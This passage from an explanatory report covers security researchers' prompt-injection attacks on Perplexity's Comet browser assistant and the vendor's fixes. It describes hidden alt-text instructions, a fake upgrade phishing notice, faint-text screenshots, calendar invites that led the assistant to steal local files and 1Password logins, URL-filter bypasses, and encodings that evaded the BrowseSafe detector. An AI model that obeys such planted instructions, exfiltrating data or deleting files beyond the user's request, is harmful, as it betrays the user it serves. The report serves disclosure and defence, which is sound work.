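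Google Docs did not handle the HTML container well, and the assistant displayed the raw code instead of a clickable link. The researchers removed the code and told the assistant to create the link itself.

The researchers then tried hiding the instructions in an image so that readers could not find them by highlighting the text. Putting the instructions in the image's file name worked only some of the time. Alternative text, a description attached to an image for search engines and for programs that read pages aloud to blind users, worked better. The researchers shrank the image and placed it behind the document's ordinary text. Neither highlighting the text nor hovering over the image revealed the instructions. To find them, a person would have to know that the image was there, select it and open its description. ActiveFence's tester lost track of the image himself when he needed to change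 the instructions.

| Placement | How a person could find the instructions | Result reported by ActiveFence |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible element on a web page | Read the page's source code | Worked persistently once the researchers had a successful prompt |
| White text in a Google Doc | Highlight the text | Comet refused at first, then followed a revised version consistently |
| File name of an image | Check the image's file name | Worked in some cases |
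| Alternative text of a tiny image behind other text | Locate the image and open its description | Worked |

Blind readers are the most likely to notice the last version, because their screen readers might read the instructions aloud. The alternative text may have reached the model through the accessibility tree, which screen readers also use. ActiveFence could not see this part of the process and does not say how the text reached the model.

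Perplexity could defend against this placement with ordinary code that drops the alternative text of images too small or too well covered to see. Dropping all alternative text would be simpler, but it would give the assistant less information about the pictures in a document. Neither change would stop an attacker who put the instructions in the alternative text of a normal, visible picture.

ActiveFence says its final version worked "across Google Workspace", Google's set of office programs, but its post demonstrates this only in Google Docs. Olejnik mentions slides too, but does not describe a test of his own.

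### The false upgrade notice

The researchers copied the idea from a real warning Comet displayed during testing, which said they had made too many requests and should upgrade to get more.

1. The attacker shares a document with hidden instructions in it.
2. The user asks the assistant to summarise the document.
3. The assistant displays a message in its own panel telling the user to upgrade, with a link.
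4. The link opens a copy of Perplexity's upgrade page, and the attacker captures any payment details the user enters there.

The researchers built the copy with Lovable, the service Guardio had used for its fake Walmart shop, and adjusted it with Cursor, an AI code editor.

The link looked genuine because Comet's panel displays Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. A Markdown link has a label and a web address, and the reader sees only the label. Such links are useful for an assistant that lists its sources, but here the label was an invitation to upgrade, and the user had to check the address separately to see where it led.

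An upgrade notice is a clever pretext because it also explains why the summary is missing. ActiveFence reports that the injected instructions overrode the user's request and restricted the assistant's ability to summarise. Olejnik describes a false notice followed by a normal-looking answer. A user could believe either version, and the second might seem safer because the assistant still appears to be working normally.

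This attack did less damage than the email thefts in the April audit or the Reddit attack in August. The assistant took nothing from the user's accounts, and the user still had to click the link and enter a card number. The attack more closely resembles the false login link in Cato's HashJack tests. Ordinary phishing imitates a company from outside, in an email or on another site, but this message appeared where Comet's own notices appear, so a user who distrusts emails about billing may still trust it.

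The panel could display images as well as links, so it might also have allowed data to leak through image addresses, a method a Hacker News participant had described in August. ActiveFence does not report testing this.

### Refusals, a rate limit and the word "please"

Comet blocked the researchers' first attempts. They kept trying until they reached the request limit, after which their injected instructions began to work. The limit warnings stopped while they were drafting their post, but the instructions continued to work.

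ActiveFence offers three possible explanations and did not test any of them.

- Comet may have used several models interchangeably. The free version did not tell users which model had answered, and identical questions sometimes got answers in a different tone.
- Comet may have switched to a smaller model, or one on the user's own machine, once the researchers reached the limit. Its answers had become faster and simpler at that point.
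- Comet may have remembered or stored earlier responses. The same instructions got different responses in later conversations, and those hidden in images worked when the researchers first tried them in a new conversation.

A smaller model would explain the faster answers and might also be easier to manipulate. It is less clear why the attack would keep working after the warnings stopped, unless Perplexity kept the researchers on the smaller model without telling them. Chance could also explain the result, since ActiveFence does not say how many attempts it made before and after the limit. Settling the question would require running the same instructions many times in new conversations, with a known model, both before and after the limit.

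If Comet did switch to a weaker model, the assistant would have become easier to manipulate just when the user was expecting a real message about the limit.

The Google Doc version also failed at first, because the assistant recognised the instructions and refused to summarise the document. One of the researchers then added "please" to his request, and the assistant complied. After some changes to the hidden text, the attack worked consistently without "please". An attacker can't control the victim's wording, so this isn't a useful technique, and a single success may have been luck. Still, it resembles the misspelt warning in the April audit, where a small change in wording also seemed to determine whether the assistant resisted.

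ActiveFence acknowledges that Comet refused in many cases, but objects that a refusal "doesn't help the user at all". It wants the assistant to filter out the malicious instructions and summarise the rest. That would be more convenient, and it would stop someone from making a document impossible to summarise by planting an obvious attack in it. But refusing does help, because a user who gets no summary also gets no phishing link, and a refusal that gives its reason warns them that something is wrong with the document. Filtering is riskier than refusing when the assistant might miss some of the malicious instructions.

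The post also includes a response from the Comet assistant stating that its environment prioritized instructions on a page over its default rules. ActiveFence notes that this is not an official statement, although it matches what the researchers saw. A model can produce a plausible account of its design without access to the facts, so the response is poor evidence of how Perplexity built Comet.

### From "non-applicable" to a higher severity

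ActiveFence documented the flaw on 14 September 2025 and submitted it to Perplexity's public bug bounty two days later. Perplexity marked the report "non-applicable" on 25 September, one week before it made Comet available to everyone. On 30 September, ActiveFence asked for approval to publish. Its timeline does not record an answer. ActiveFence published the post on 6 October.

Three days later, Perplexity reclassified the report as "Markdown/HTML Injection" and raised its severity. ActiveFence took the post down on 11 October so Perplexity could fix the flaw, then restored it with more detail on 15 October.

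ActiveFence does not give Perplexity's reasons for the first verdict or the final severity rating. A reviewer who saw only misleading text in the assistant's panel might have treated the problem as the manipulation of a person, as Google did with HashJack. That would be a weak reason to reject the report if it included the payment page. A website would have a security flaw if a stranger could place a false billing notice in its interface, and the harm to the user is the same when an assistant displays the notice.

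The new classification covers a familiar type of flaw in which a program displays text from an outside source, including any links or forms, as part of its own interface. It describes how the panel displayed the model's output, not why the model followed the instructions in the document. Perplexity could have fixed the display with ordinary code, for example by showing the full address of every link or asking the user before opening one. That would have made the false notice less convincing, but the assistant would still have followed the hidden instructions and could still have told the user in plain text to visit the attacker's site. ActiveFence does not say which part, if any, Perplexity fixed.

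Perplexity changed its position on all three rejected reports at about the same time. TIME published Perplexity's statement about CometJacking on 7 October, Perplexity reclassified ActiveFence's report on 9 October, and it acknowledged on 10 October that it had mishandled HashJack. Publicity seems the most likely reason for the ActiveFence reclassification, since ActiveFence's timeline lists no change in Perplexity's position in the eleven days between the rejection and the blog post. Perplexity may also have been reviewing its rejected reports for other reasons.

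Publishing may have helped ActiveFence get a response, but it also left a description of the attack public for five days with no recorded fix from Perplexity. Taking the post down could only limit further exposure.

### What later versions of the post reveal about a fix

ActiveFence's post exists in several versions, and their differences give some indication of what happened next.

| Version | Note about work with Perplexity | Timeline | Passage about paying users |
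|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveFence, restored in October 2025 | Yes | Ends on 15 October | No |
| ActiveFence, dated 30 December 2025 | No | None | Yes |
| Sadek, on Alice's website | No | Ends on 15 October | Yes |

The October version opens with a note that Perplexity had raised the classification and that ActiveFence was working with the company "to ensure the issue is fully resolved".

The note is missing from both the December version of ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) and the version on Alice's website, which lists Mo Sadek, the company's technical marketing director, as an author. ActiveFence might have removed the note because Perplexity had completed the repair, but neither version contains that explanation. In late November 2026, the timeline on Alice's website still ended with the restoration of the post.

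Both later versions have a passage about paying users. In *Perplexing*, Sadek (2025) writes that the attack worked on users of the free product but not on subscribers to Perplexity's Pro plan. He suggests this is because Pro subscribers can choose their model, and the models on offer may have stronger protections. He accepts that these models cost more to run, but argues that everyone should get the best available security controls. He is a technical marketing director at a company that sells such controls, so he has an interest in that conclusion, though it is reasonable in this case. Free users were vulnerable to the attack and, if ActiveFence is right about Perplexity's limits, were also the most likely to have seen a real upgrade notice.

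The difference between the plans somewhat supports the guess that a change of model made the attack work. The evidence would be stronger if Sadek had named the models or said how often he tried the attack on each plan.

The passage uses the present tense, but the December version doesn't establish whether the attack still worked at the end of 2025. It says that free access for everyone had begun "just last week", which was true only in early October, so the text was already out of date when ActiveFence put the December date on it. The versions together show that Perplexity accepted the flaw and that ActiveFence expected a repair, but they don't confirm one.

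### Pale blue text on a yellow background

Comet also lets users take a screenshot of a website and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib found that these screenshots could pass instructions to the assistant that the user had not noticed.

1. The attacker puts an image on a web page, with instructions in faint light blue text on a yellow background.
2. The user takes a screenshot that includes the image and asks the assistant a question about it.
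3. The system recovers the faint text, and the model receives it together with the user's question.
4. The assistant follows the instructions and uses its browser tools.

The demonstration used a picture of a yellow wall with wooden shutters, and the user asked who the author was. Willison wrote on his weblog that the hidden text directed the assistant to find the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, then open an outside web address that included the email address. The Reddit attack in August had started with the same account page, but went on to obtain a login code.

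An email address alone does not let an attacker into an account, so this demonstration exposed less than the one in August. It is still serious because text in a picture got the assistant to open a private page and send out what it found there. With different instructions, the assistant might have opened the user's inbox. Chaikin and Sahib do not report how often the attack worked.

Software can read text that people miss because it receives an image as numbers, with a set of colour values for each pixel. If the blue value is 100 in the background and 110 in the letters, a person would probably see plain yellow, but a program can detect the difference. White text on a perfectly white page worked in ActiveFence's document, but it could not be recovered from a screenshot because the letters and background would have identical colour values.

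Attackers might not need their own website, since many sites let visitors post pictures. But the victim would have to take a screenshot of the attacker's picture and ask the assistant about it, which people do less often than they ask for a summary. Guardio found in March 2026 that Comet's assistant sometimes takes screenshots by itself during a task. Chaikin and Sahib tested only screenshots that the user had taken, but if faint text in the assistant's own screenshots had the same effect, the attack would reach many more people.

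In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already raised the possibility of hiding instructions in an image, and Olejnik called the Comet version "the inevitable one".

### Why a filter on page text misses the screenshot

A web page normally stores an image as a separate file and includes only its address in the HTML. Brave's injected instructions were part of the picture, so a filter that searched the page's text would have missed them. ActiveFence's alternative text was invisible to readers, but a program could still search it.

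To catch the screenshot attack, a filter has to check whatever the system recovers from the image, so the difficulty depends on how Comet reads screenshots. Chaikin and Sahib thought it might use optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into ordinary text, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is closed. Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers* also describes the use of OCR as an inference, while Olejnik and PPC Land present it as fact.

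If Comet uses a separate OCR program, Perplexity can filter the extracted text before it reaches the model, as it would check a web page. The browser could also show users the text before sending it, so they could spot instructions they hadn't seen in the picture. If Comet instead uses a model that reads images directly, as many current models can, the hidden instructions may never exist as separate text for a filter to search. Perplexity would then need a detector that can read images, or an extra OCR program, which might miss words the model can read.

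Screenshots also make it harder to separate the user's instructions from untrusted content. The picture is attached to the user's question, so a simple system might treat all the text in it as coming from the user, even though the attacker wrote some of it. Comet would have to treat text in a screenshot of a website as no more trustworthy than text on the site itself.

Checking the assistant's actions against the user's question avoids this problem because it doesn't require finding the hidden text. A user who asks who made a picture may want the assistant to search the web, but has given it no reason to open their Perplexity account. A rule that allowed searches but blocked access to logged-in accounts would have stopped Brave's demonstration, regardless of how Comet reads images.

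Attackers hide instructions mainly to keep people from noticing them, but a model may also obey visible text. Chaikin and Sahib found that Fellou, another AI browser, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible text on a page as trusted. Asking Fellou to open the attacker's page was enough to start the attack. A filter that removed only invisible text would not have stopped it.

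### No recorded reply or fix

Brave discovered the screenshot flaw on 1 October and reported it to Perplexity the same day. On 2 October, Brave told Perplexity that it planned to publish its findings. Perplexity opened Comet to the general public that day, so anyone who downloaded the browser may have received a version with the flaw. Brave published its findings on 21 October.

Brave's timeline for the August attack included an acknowledgment from Perplexity, a first fix and Brave's own tests. The October timeline lists only the report, the notice and the publication. Brave may have recorded less this time, since its timeline for Fellou is just as short, so the missing entries do not prove that Perplexity ignored the report. PPC Land writes that Brave published "after Perplexity allegedly dismissed earlier reports". This seems to refer to LayerX's reports, since Brave's timeline lists no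 rejection.

Later sources do not show whether Perplexity fixed the screenshot flaw. Willison wrote that it was unclear from Brave's post whether either company had dealt with its flaw. Brave later updated the post to link to its findings about the Opera Neon browser, but added nothing about a fix in Comet. Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* mentions the follow-up disclosures and says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser, but does not say that Perplexity fixed the flaw.

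Perplexity's security team published its blog post on prompt injection the day after Brave's disclosure. PPC Land quotes from the post but reports no fix for the screenshot flaw. It also notes that Perplexity had not published a list of which flaws it had addressed and which remained.

Perplexity could have repaired the flaw on its servers without announcing it. A failed attempt to repeat Brave's demonstration would not show whether Comet now treated text in screenshots as untrusted or a newer model had merely ignored that wording.

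## Calendar invitations and emails that directed Comet, late 2025 to 2026

On 22 October 2025, the day after Brave published the screenshot attack, Zenity Labs told Perplexity that a calendar invitation could make the Comet assistant read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. Twelve days later it reported that a similar invitation could lead the assistant into the user's password manager. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the AI agent security company Zenity, published both findings in March 2026 under the names PleaseFix and PerplexedBrowser. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) explains that PleaseFix covers flaws in several AI browsers and PerplexedBrowser covers the ones in Comet. The name PleaseFix alludes to ClickFix, the scam that Guardio had adapted for its false CAPTCHA.

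### From a job interview to a file on the disk

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on local files. The researchers set up Google accounts for an attacker and a victim, then sent calendar invitations from the attacker's account to the victim's.

1. The attacker sends an invitation to a job interview. Its description begins with believable details such as names and an agenda, followed by a long run of empty lines and then the injected instructions.
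2. The user asks the assistant to accept the meeting.
3. The assistant reads the whole description. The injected instructions claim that the calendar's "Yes" button is broken and offer a false button, which sends the assistant to the attacker's website.
4. The website has a real button for accepting the meeting, and clicking it leads to an address on the user's own disk.
5. Further instructions on the site, written in Hebrew, present the search through the user's folders as a treasure hunt. The assistant finds the file the attacker wants, opens it and reads it.
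6. The instructions tell the assistant to make a "code" out of what it has read. It opens the attacker's address with that code written into it, and the attacker's server records the contents of the file.

The file in the demonstration held dummy login details.

Zenity Labs had studied how Comet represents pages, and its attack copied two of Comet's own formats. Comet gives each clickable element on a page an internal number, so the researchers numbered their fake button too. They had also extracted Perplexity's standing instructions to the model and found a format that Comet uses for internal reminders, which they used for their claim about the broken button. Trail of Bits had used fake system instructions in the April audit, but Zenity's copied the format of the real ones.

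Zenity Labs calls the result "intent collision", meaning that the model merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan. To set this up, the researchers wrote in the invitation that accepting the meeting involved opening links and files. They also avoided words such as "password" and found that Hebrew made it easier to get past Comet's safeguards. They do not report how often the same instructions worked in English.

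The user did not need to change any settings. At the time, Comet opened local folders whenever a user asked it to, and the assistant only needed access to the user's calendar. The attack starts only when the user asks Comet to deal with the invitation, so someone who accepts meetings by hand is safe from it. Zenity Labs calls the attack zero-click, which is accurate in that the user never clicks on anything the attacker made.

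A user watching the screen might not have noticed the theft either. One word in the invitation made Comet open the attacker's site in the background, so the calendar stayed on screen. In one run, Comet warned the user after it had sent the data, and in another, which took place entirely in the background, it gave no warning.

Zenity Labs gives no success rate and argues that the rate matters little, because an attacker can test invitations on their own account until one works with many different requests, then send it to the real target once. Guardio's refund scam also relied on being able to test in advance. Zenity Labs adds that this testing is noisy, which gives defenders a chance to spot the attacker. Perplexity is well placed to do this because the assistant's model runs on its servers.

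### Why local files are different

When injected instructions send the assistant to a website, the damage is limited to accounts the user is logged in to, and the website can add its own checks, such as a bank requiring a second code before a transfer. Text files on a laptop have neither protection, because the operating system usually lets the browser read any file the user can read.

Much of the advice from earlier cases therefore doesn't protect the files. Closing the tabs that contain an employer's data leaves the files on the disk. A separate browser profile, like the one Brave built, has its own cookies but normally shares the same disk.

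People also keep things on their computers that they would never put online. Zenity Labs gives the examples of notes, password lists, forgotten backups and API keys, which are codes that let a program use an online service in its owner's name. One short file of this kind can give an attacker access to several other systems. A web address holds a limited amount of text, so the method works better for stealing passwords and keys than large documents.

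Ordinary browsers can also display local files, at addresses that begin with "file://", but generally only when the user opens one. Chromium normally refuses to follow a link from a website to a local file. Comet's assistant opened local files by following instructions on a stranger's web page. Zenity Labs does not explain whether Comet lacked Chromium's protection or the assistant opened the address itself after it clicked the button.

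### The January fix and the way around it

Perplexity took this report more seriously than those from LayerX, Cato and ActiveFence. Zenity Labs gives the following timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity Labs reports the attack on local files |
| 21 November 2025 | Bugcrowd changes the report's severity to P1, or critical |
| 4 December 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix |
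| 17 December 2025 | The two companies meet to discuss possible repairs |
| 23 January 2026 | Perplexity issues a fix and asks Zenity Labs to confirm it |
| 27 January 2026 | Zenity Labs confirms that the original attack fails, but finds and reports a bypass |
| 11 February 2026 | Perplexity issues another patch |
| 13 February 2026 | Zenity Labs tests the patch and confirms that it works |

Zenity Labs had planned to publish after 90 days but extended this to 120 when it found the bypass. The delay kept the attack from becoming public while it still worked. Brave's Reddit disclosure had exposed users to a working attack because that fix was also incomplete.

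The January fix used program code, rather than instructions to the model, to block the assistant from opening "file://" addresses, which point to files on the user's disk. Zenity Labs got around the block and moved through the user's folders again by putting "view-source:" in front of these addresses. Chromium accepts this prefix before another address and shows the underlying text of whatever is there. The address no longer begins with "file", but the browser still goes to the same place on the disk.

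Perplexity has not published the check's code. The bypass suggests that the check compared the start of the address with a forbidden pattern without determining what the browser would end up opening.

The February patch closed this route, but Zenity later got past the filter by adding "#.pdf" or "#.html" to the end of the address, according to its *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*. The part of an address after "#" is the fragment, which Cato had used to carry instructions in HashJack. A browser does not use the fragment to find a file, so a text file's address with "#.pdf" after it still opens the text file.

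| Address the assistant tries to open | What the filter probably checked | What the browser opens |
|---|---|---|
| A local file's address | It begins with "file://", so the filter blocks it | Nothing |
| The same address after "view-source:" | It begins with something else | The text of the local file or folder |
| The same address followed by "#.pdf" | It ends like the address of a PDF | The original local file |

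Perplexity may have allowed PDF and HTML files so that people could ask the assistant about documents they had opened from their disk. Zenity does not give a reason for the gap.

A more reliable check would strip any prefix and fragment from the address, then allow only the schemes the assistant needs. Better still, Perplexity could run the assistant's browsing in a process that the operating system blocks from reading the user's files. An attacker then couldn't reach those files, however the address was written.

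In a post about the fix, Zenity contrasts "hard boundaries", which program code enforces, with "soft guardrails", which depend on a model's judgement. It argues that only hard boundaries reliably prevent an attack, and cites Perplexity's block as a good example. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the two bypasses show that a rule in code must cover every form of the forbidden action. The bypasses did at least result from ordinary coding errors, which are easier to repair and retest than a model's behaviour.

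According to the same post, Perplexity patched the "view-source:" bypass on the day Zenity reported it. In Zenity Labs' more specific and more believable timeline, Perplexity started work that day and issued the patch fifteen days later.

It is less clear whether Perplexity has fixed the bypass that uses the "#" suffix. Zenity says it reported the additional bypasses, but gives no date for this one and does not mention a fix. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, a report from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, says Perplexity has since fixed the flaw that let Comet reach local files. That fix may also cover the "#" bypass.

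### Programs that run on the user's own machine

SC Media reported on a talk in which Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, showed a calendar invitation taking over an entire PC through Comet in about five seconds. SC Media attributes this to Comet's ability to write to local files as well as read them. The takeover goes further than the theft Zenity Labs had published in March.

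Zenity also describes a way to take over a computer without opening files. Many developer programs run a small web server at localhost, an address that normally only the same computer can reach. These programs often accept requests from every visitor, because the visitor is expected to be the computer's user. Zenity found that Comet's assistant could open localhost pages freely. In its demonstration, the assistant used Ollama, which runs language models on a personal computer, and Open WebUI, which provides a web page for controlling them, to open a reverse shell. This is a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker type commands on it.

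Blocking "file://" addresses cannot stop this attack, because localhost pages use the same scheme as ordinary websites. The attack works only if the victim is running suitable programs, so it threatens developers much more than people who use Comet for shopping and email. Google and Microsoft tried to block the assistants in Chrome and Edge from accessing localhost, but Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity quickly got around those blocks too.

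Zenity told all five browser makers about its findings before the talk. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some issued fixes and others argued that their products were working as intended, but it does not specify which companies did which. SC Media reports that only Google patched everything Zenity had reported to it. Perplexity must therefore have left at least one reported flaw in Comet unpatched at that point, possibly the localhost route.

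### The unlocked password manager

Zenity Labs' other report from March concerns 1Password, a password manager that stores logins in an encrypted vault. Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password's maker in September 2025 to help Comet users log in to websites more smoothly through the 1Password browser extension.

Anyone who signs in to 1Password on a new device needs both the account password and a Secret Key, a long code that the user's device generates and 1Password cannot recover. These protections apply at sign-in, but the Comet assistant works in a browser where the user has already signed in.

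According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* report on 1Password, the attack depended on three conditions.

- The user had installed the 1Password extension in Comet.
- The extension was unlocked. In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default.
- The extension could sign the user in to 1Password's website automatically, which was also the default.

The user's part was again to ask Comet to handle an invitation.

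1. The assistant reads the invitation, which has ordinary meeting details at the top and injected instructions far below them.
2. A false button and a false system reminder direct it to a link that leads to 1Password's website. The extension signs it in.
3. Following a short story in Hebrew and English about a woman guiding her assistant, it searches the vault for a login and opens the entry.
4. It reveals the password, which the page normally hides behind dots, and reads it together with the username.
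5. It opens an address on the attacker's server that contains both, supposedly to confirm the meeting.
6. It returns to the calendar and reports that it has completed the task.

The assistant clicked through the vault as its owner would, so the attacker did not have to break 1Password's encryption. Comet's existing block on the browser's own password manager did not prevent this, because 1Password's vault opens as an ordinary website.

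In an extended version of the attack, the assistant went to the account settings to change the password that protects the whole vault. The extension filled in the current password, and the assistant entered a new one chosen by the attacker. 1Password then offered an Emergency Kit, a document for recovering the account, and the assistant copied the email address and Secret Key from it. The attacker could use these and the new password, which the owner didn't know, to sign in from another device.

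Zenity Labs points out two settings that would have prevented the full takeover. If the account required an additional login step (multi-factor authentication), the attacker could not have signed in with the stolen details. If an employer managed logins through single sign-on, the assistant could not have changed the password without an administrator's approval. Neither setting would have stopped the assistant from copying logins from the open vault.

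SC Media wrote that the researchers could steal all the passwords in the vault. This fairly describes the possible harm, though Zenity Labs' basic demonstration took a single login. Zenity Labs says the same method could take more, and the account takeover would expose everything.

### What 1Password and Perplexity changed

Zenity Labs reported the vault attack to both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password replied the next day. Three weeks later it concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product, but said the report had contributed to planned security improvements. On 30 January 2026 it published an advisory and added protective settings. One turns off automatic sign-in to its website, and another makes the extension ask before it fills in a password. The question appears in a pop-up that the assistant cannot see. Zenity Labs says the attack would have failed with both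 settings turned on.

Perplexity acknowledged the report on 4 December and introduced three changes by 13 February. It used this attack to improve its detection of prompt injection, made the assistant stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, and let users and companies name websites where the assistant may not act. Zenity Labs considers the last of these the strongest. Blocking 1Password's site would have stopped the whole attack.

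But most of the dependable protection was optional. When Zenity Labs published, 1Password still signed users in automatically unless they changed the setting, and Comet's assistant could still open the vault unless the user had blocked it. Zenity's press release is more reassuring, stating that Perplexity "addressed the underlying browser-side agent execution issue" before publication. This fits the block on local files better than the changes for 1Password. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* also covers both attacks.

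According to the press release, 1Password traced the root cause to Perplexity's browser. That is mostly right, since a browser without an assistant would not have followed instructions in an invitation. But 1Password had agreed to work with an AI browser, and its default settings left the vault unlocked for hours. Perplexity could probably have protected everyone by adding 1Password's website to its existing list of sites the assistant can't access. The extension could still have filled in logins on other sites, and few people need an assistant to browse their vault.

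### An email that led Comet to delete files

In December 2025, while Perplexity was still working on the fix for local files, the AI security company Straiker reported that an email with politely worded instructions had led Comet to delete files from a user's Google Drive after the user made a routine request to tidy up.

Most of the attacks on Comet aimed to send private data to the attacker, so a defence could concentrate on outgoing data. Deleting a file sends the attacker nothing, so a browser that refused to contact unknown servers, or that checked every outgoing address for private text, would not stop it. The assistant only has to read the email and have permission to change the user's files, either through the browser's login or through a connector like those in LayerX's CometJacking report. The attacker gains no information but can still sabotage a business or disrupt a colleague's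 work.

Comparing the assistant's actions with the user's request is also less useful here than it was against the calendar attacks, because tidying often involves deleting things, whereas accepting a meeting never requires searching the user's disk. Polite wording makes the email harder to filter, since real colleagues also write to ask for old files to be cleared away. The assistant would have to know whether the sender had the right to decide which files to delete, and it can't tell that from the text of an email.

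Limiting deletion looks more promising. Comet could list the files and wait for the user's approval before deleting them, which would be less tiresome than approving every page the assistant opens. It could also let the assistant move files to Google Drive's bin but never empty it. Google keeps files there for 30 days, so a user who noticed in time could restore them.

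## Perplexity's injection detector and its measured performance

Most of Perplexity's fixes to Comet each closed a single route of attack. In November 2025 the company also released BrowseSafe, a detector meant to find injected instructions anywhere in a page's text. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), from Perplexity and Purdue University, describe it in *BrowseSafe*. In October 2026 researchers from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers followed it with BrowseSafe++, which has smaller detectors and a much larger collection of pages containing attacks. The two papers contain the most detailed public measurements of Perplexity's defences, but neither reports a test of Comet itself.

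### Where the detector sits

BrowseSafe is a language model built only to decide whether a page's HTML contains instructions meant to manipulate an AI assistant. The researchers made it by fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on examples of attacked and harmless pages. It answers in under a second. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds in the same test, which is too long to wait each time an assistant opens a page.

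Zhang and colleagues describe how the detector would work inside an assistant.

1. The assistant uses a tool to read something, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. The developers have marked every tool that can return text written by outsiders.
2. The system takes the raw text and removes any summary that a model has added, because injected instructions may have influenced the summary.
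3. It divides long text into chunks. The detector checks them all at the same time, while the assistant's model plans its next step.
4. If the detector flags any chunk, the system withholds the whole page and gives the model a short notice instead. The notice leaves out the suspicious text, so that the model can't fall for it while explaining the problem to the user.
5. If the detector is unsure, the system can ask a slower and more capable model.

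Withholding the whole page is cautious, but it makes false alarms more likely on long pages. If each chunk had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, a ten-chunk page would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one. An attacker might also split an instruction between two chunks so that neither half looks suspicious. The researchers leave that problem to future work.

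The detector is one of several layers of defense. Sharma's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats* also lists limits on what the assistant's tools may do and requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. The detector runs before the model acts on a page. If it misses an attack, the tool limits restrict the damage, and a confirmation prompt gives the user a last chance to stop it.

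This design would have covered the calendar invitations that Zenity Labs used, because calendar entries count as outside text. It would probably have missed CometJacking, because the attacker's text arrived as the user's own question, not through a tool. BrowseSafe doesn't check images, so it could not have caught Brave's screenshot attack.

### What the F1 score measures

The researchers trained and tested BrowseSafe on a benchmark of 14,719 pages, keeping 3,680 of them for the test. They took text from real websites, wrapped it in HTML they generated, and inserted attacks into about half of the pages. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, because without these the model had memorised words common in attacks.

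Two figures describe a detector's results. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really contain an attack, and recall is the share of attacked pages that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

BrowseSafe had a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.841, which gives an F1 score of 0.904. PromptGuard-2, a much smaller detector from Meta, had a precision of 0.975 but found only 21 per cent of the attacks. Its F1 score was 0.35, because the formula gives more weight to the lower of the two figures.

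The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported that BrowseSafe detects 91 per cent of attacks and that nearly 10 per cent get through. The 91 per cent seems to be an F1 score, not a detection rate, because the article's figures for other models are their F1 scores. The detection rate is the recall, which was about 84 per cent, so BrowseSafe missed about 16 per cent of the attacks in its own test.

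The detector did worse on kinds of attack that were missing from its training. The researchers trained separate versions without certain examples, then tested each version on the examples it was trained without.

| What the training left out | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.905 |
| Certain websites | 0.935 |
| Certain types of attack | 0.863 |
| Certain placements | 0.788 |

The last row matters most for Comet, because the researchers who attacked it kept finding new places to put instructions. BrowseSafe was better at finding hidden instructions than visible ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on attacked and harmless pages, was 0.99 for instructions in HTML comments and 0.86 for instructions worked into a visible paragraph. Of the attack types, it did worst on those using languages other than English, at 0.82. Zenity Labs had written part of its calendar attack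 in Hebrew for much the same reason.

### Lasso's test with encoded text

On 21 December 2025, the security company Lasso published *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, 2025), which reports that BrowseSafe marked 36 per cent of the testers' attacks as safe. The testers ran the published model on its own, with no assistant behind it. A program disguised basic malicious requests in various ways and put them inside HTML.

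Underhill (2026), in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, lists which disguises worked. The table shows what each does to the word "tea".

| Disguise | Result for "tea" | BrowseSafe's performance |
|---|---|---|
| NATO phonetic alphabet | Tango Echo Alfa | Missed attacks |
| Pig Latin | eatay | Missed attacks |
| Base32 | ORSWC=== | Missed attacks |
| Hexadecimal | 746561 | Caught attacks consistently |

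Underhill suggests that hexadecimal text was more common in the model's training data. One of the testers, Or Oxenberg, gave a more general explanation in TechTalks' *Vulnerability in Perplexity's BrowseSafe shows why single models can't stop prompt injection* (2026): BrowseSafe looks for patterns of meaning in the text without decoding it, but the assistant that later receives the text may be able to decode it. He recommends that developers decode and simplify all input before passing it to the detector. This would deal only with standard codes, such as the base64 used in CometJacking.

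For an attack that BrowseSafe missed to work in Comet, the assistant would still have to decode the text and follow it. Lasso did not test that step, so its 36 per cent figure does not show how many such attacks would succeed. The figure also depends on which disguises Lasso chose and how often it used each one, so it isn't comparable with the 16 per cent that BrowseSafe missed in Perplexity's test. Lasso sells protection for AI systems and recommends that kind of protection in the same post.

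Dror and colleagues write that in almost every case the model also produced text indicating that the attack had succeeded, but Underhill describes BrowseSafe as returning only a verdict of safe or malicious. BrowseSafe is a modified language model and may be able to write other text if someone prompts it differently, so Lasso may not have run it as Perplexity intended.

Lasso also claims that none of its attacks should have succeeded according to Perplexity's own benchmark. That is wrong, because the benchmark had no category for encoded text and BrowseSafe missed some attacks even on the benchmark. But Lasso had reason to object to the marketing. It quotes Perplexity as telling developers in its release post that there was "no need to build safety rails from scratch", whereas Zhang and colleagues write that they designed BrowseSafe as one component of a larger system.

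Perplexity later published a collection of injections in which only 17 of the 38,675 attacked pages contained encoded attacks. Attackers may seldom encode their injections, or the classifier used to find the pages may have missed encoded ones, as BrowseSafe did in Lasso's test.

### From a million suspicious pages to 32,187 attacks

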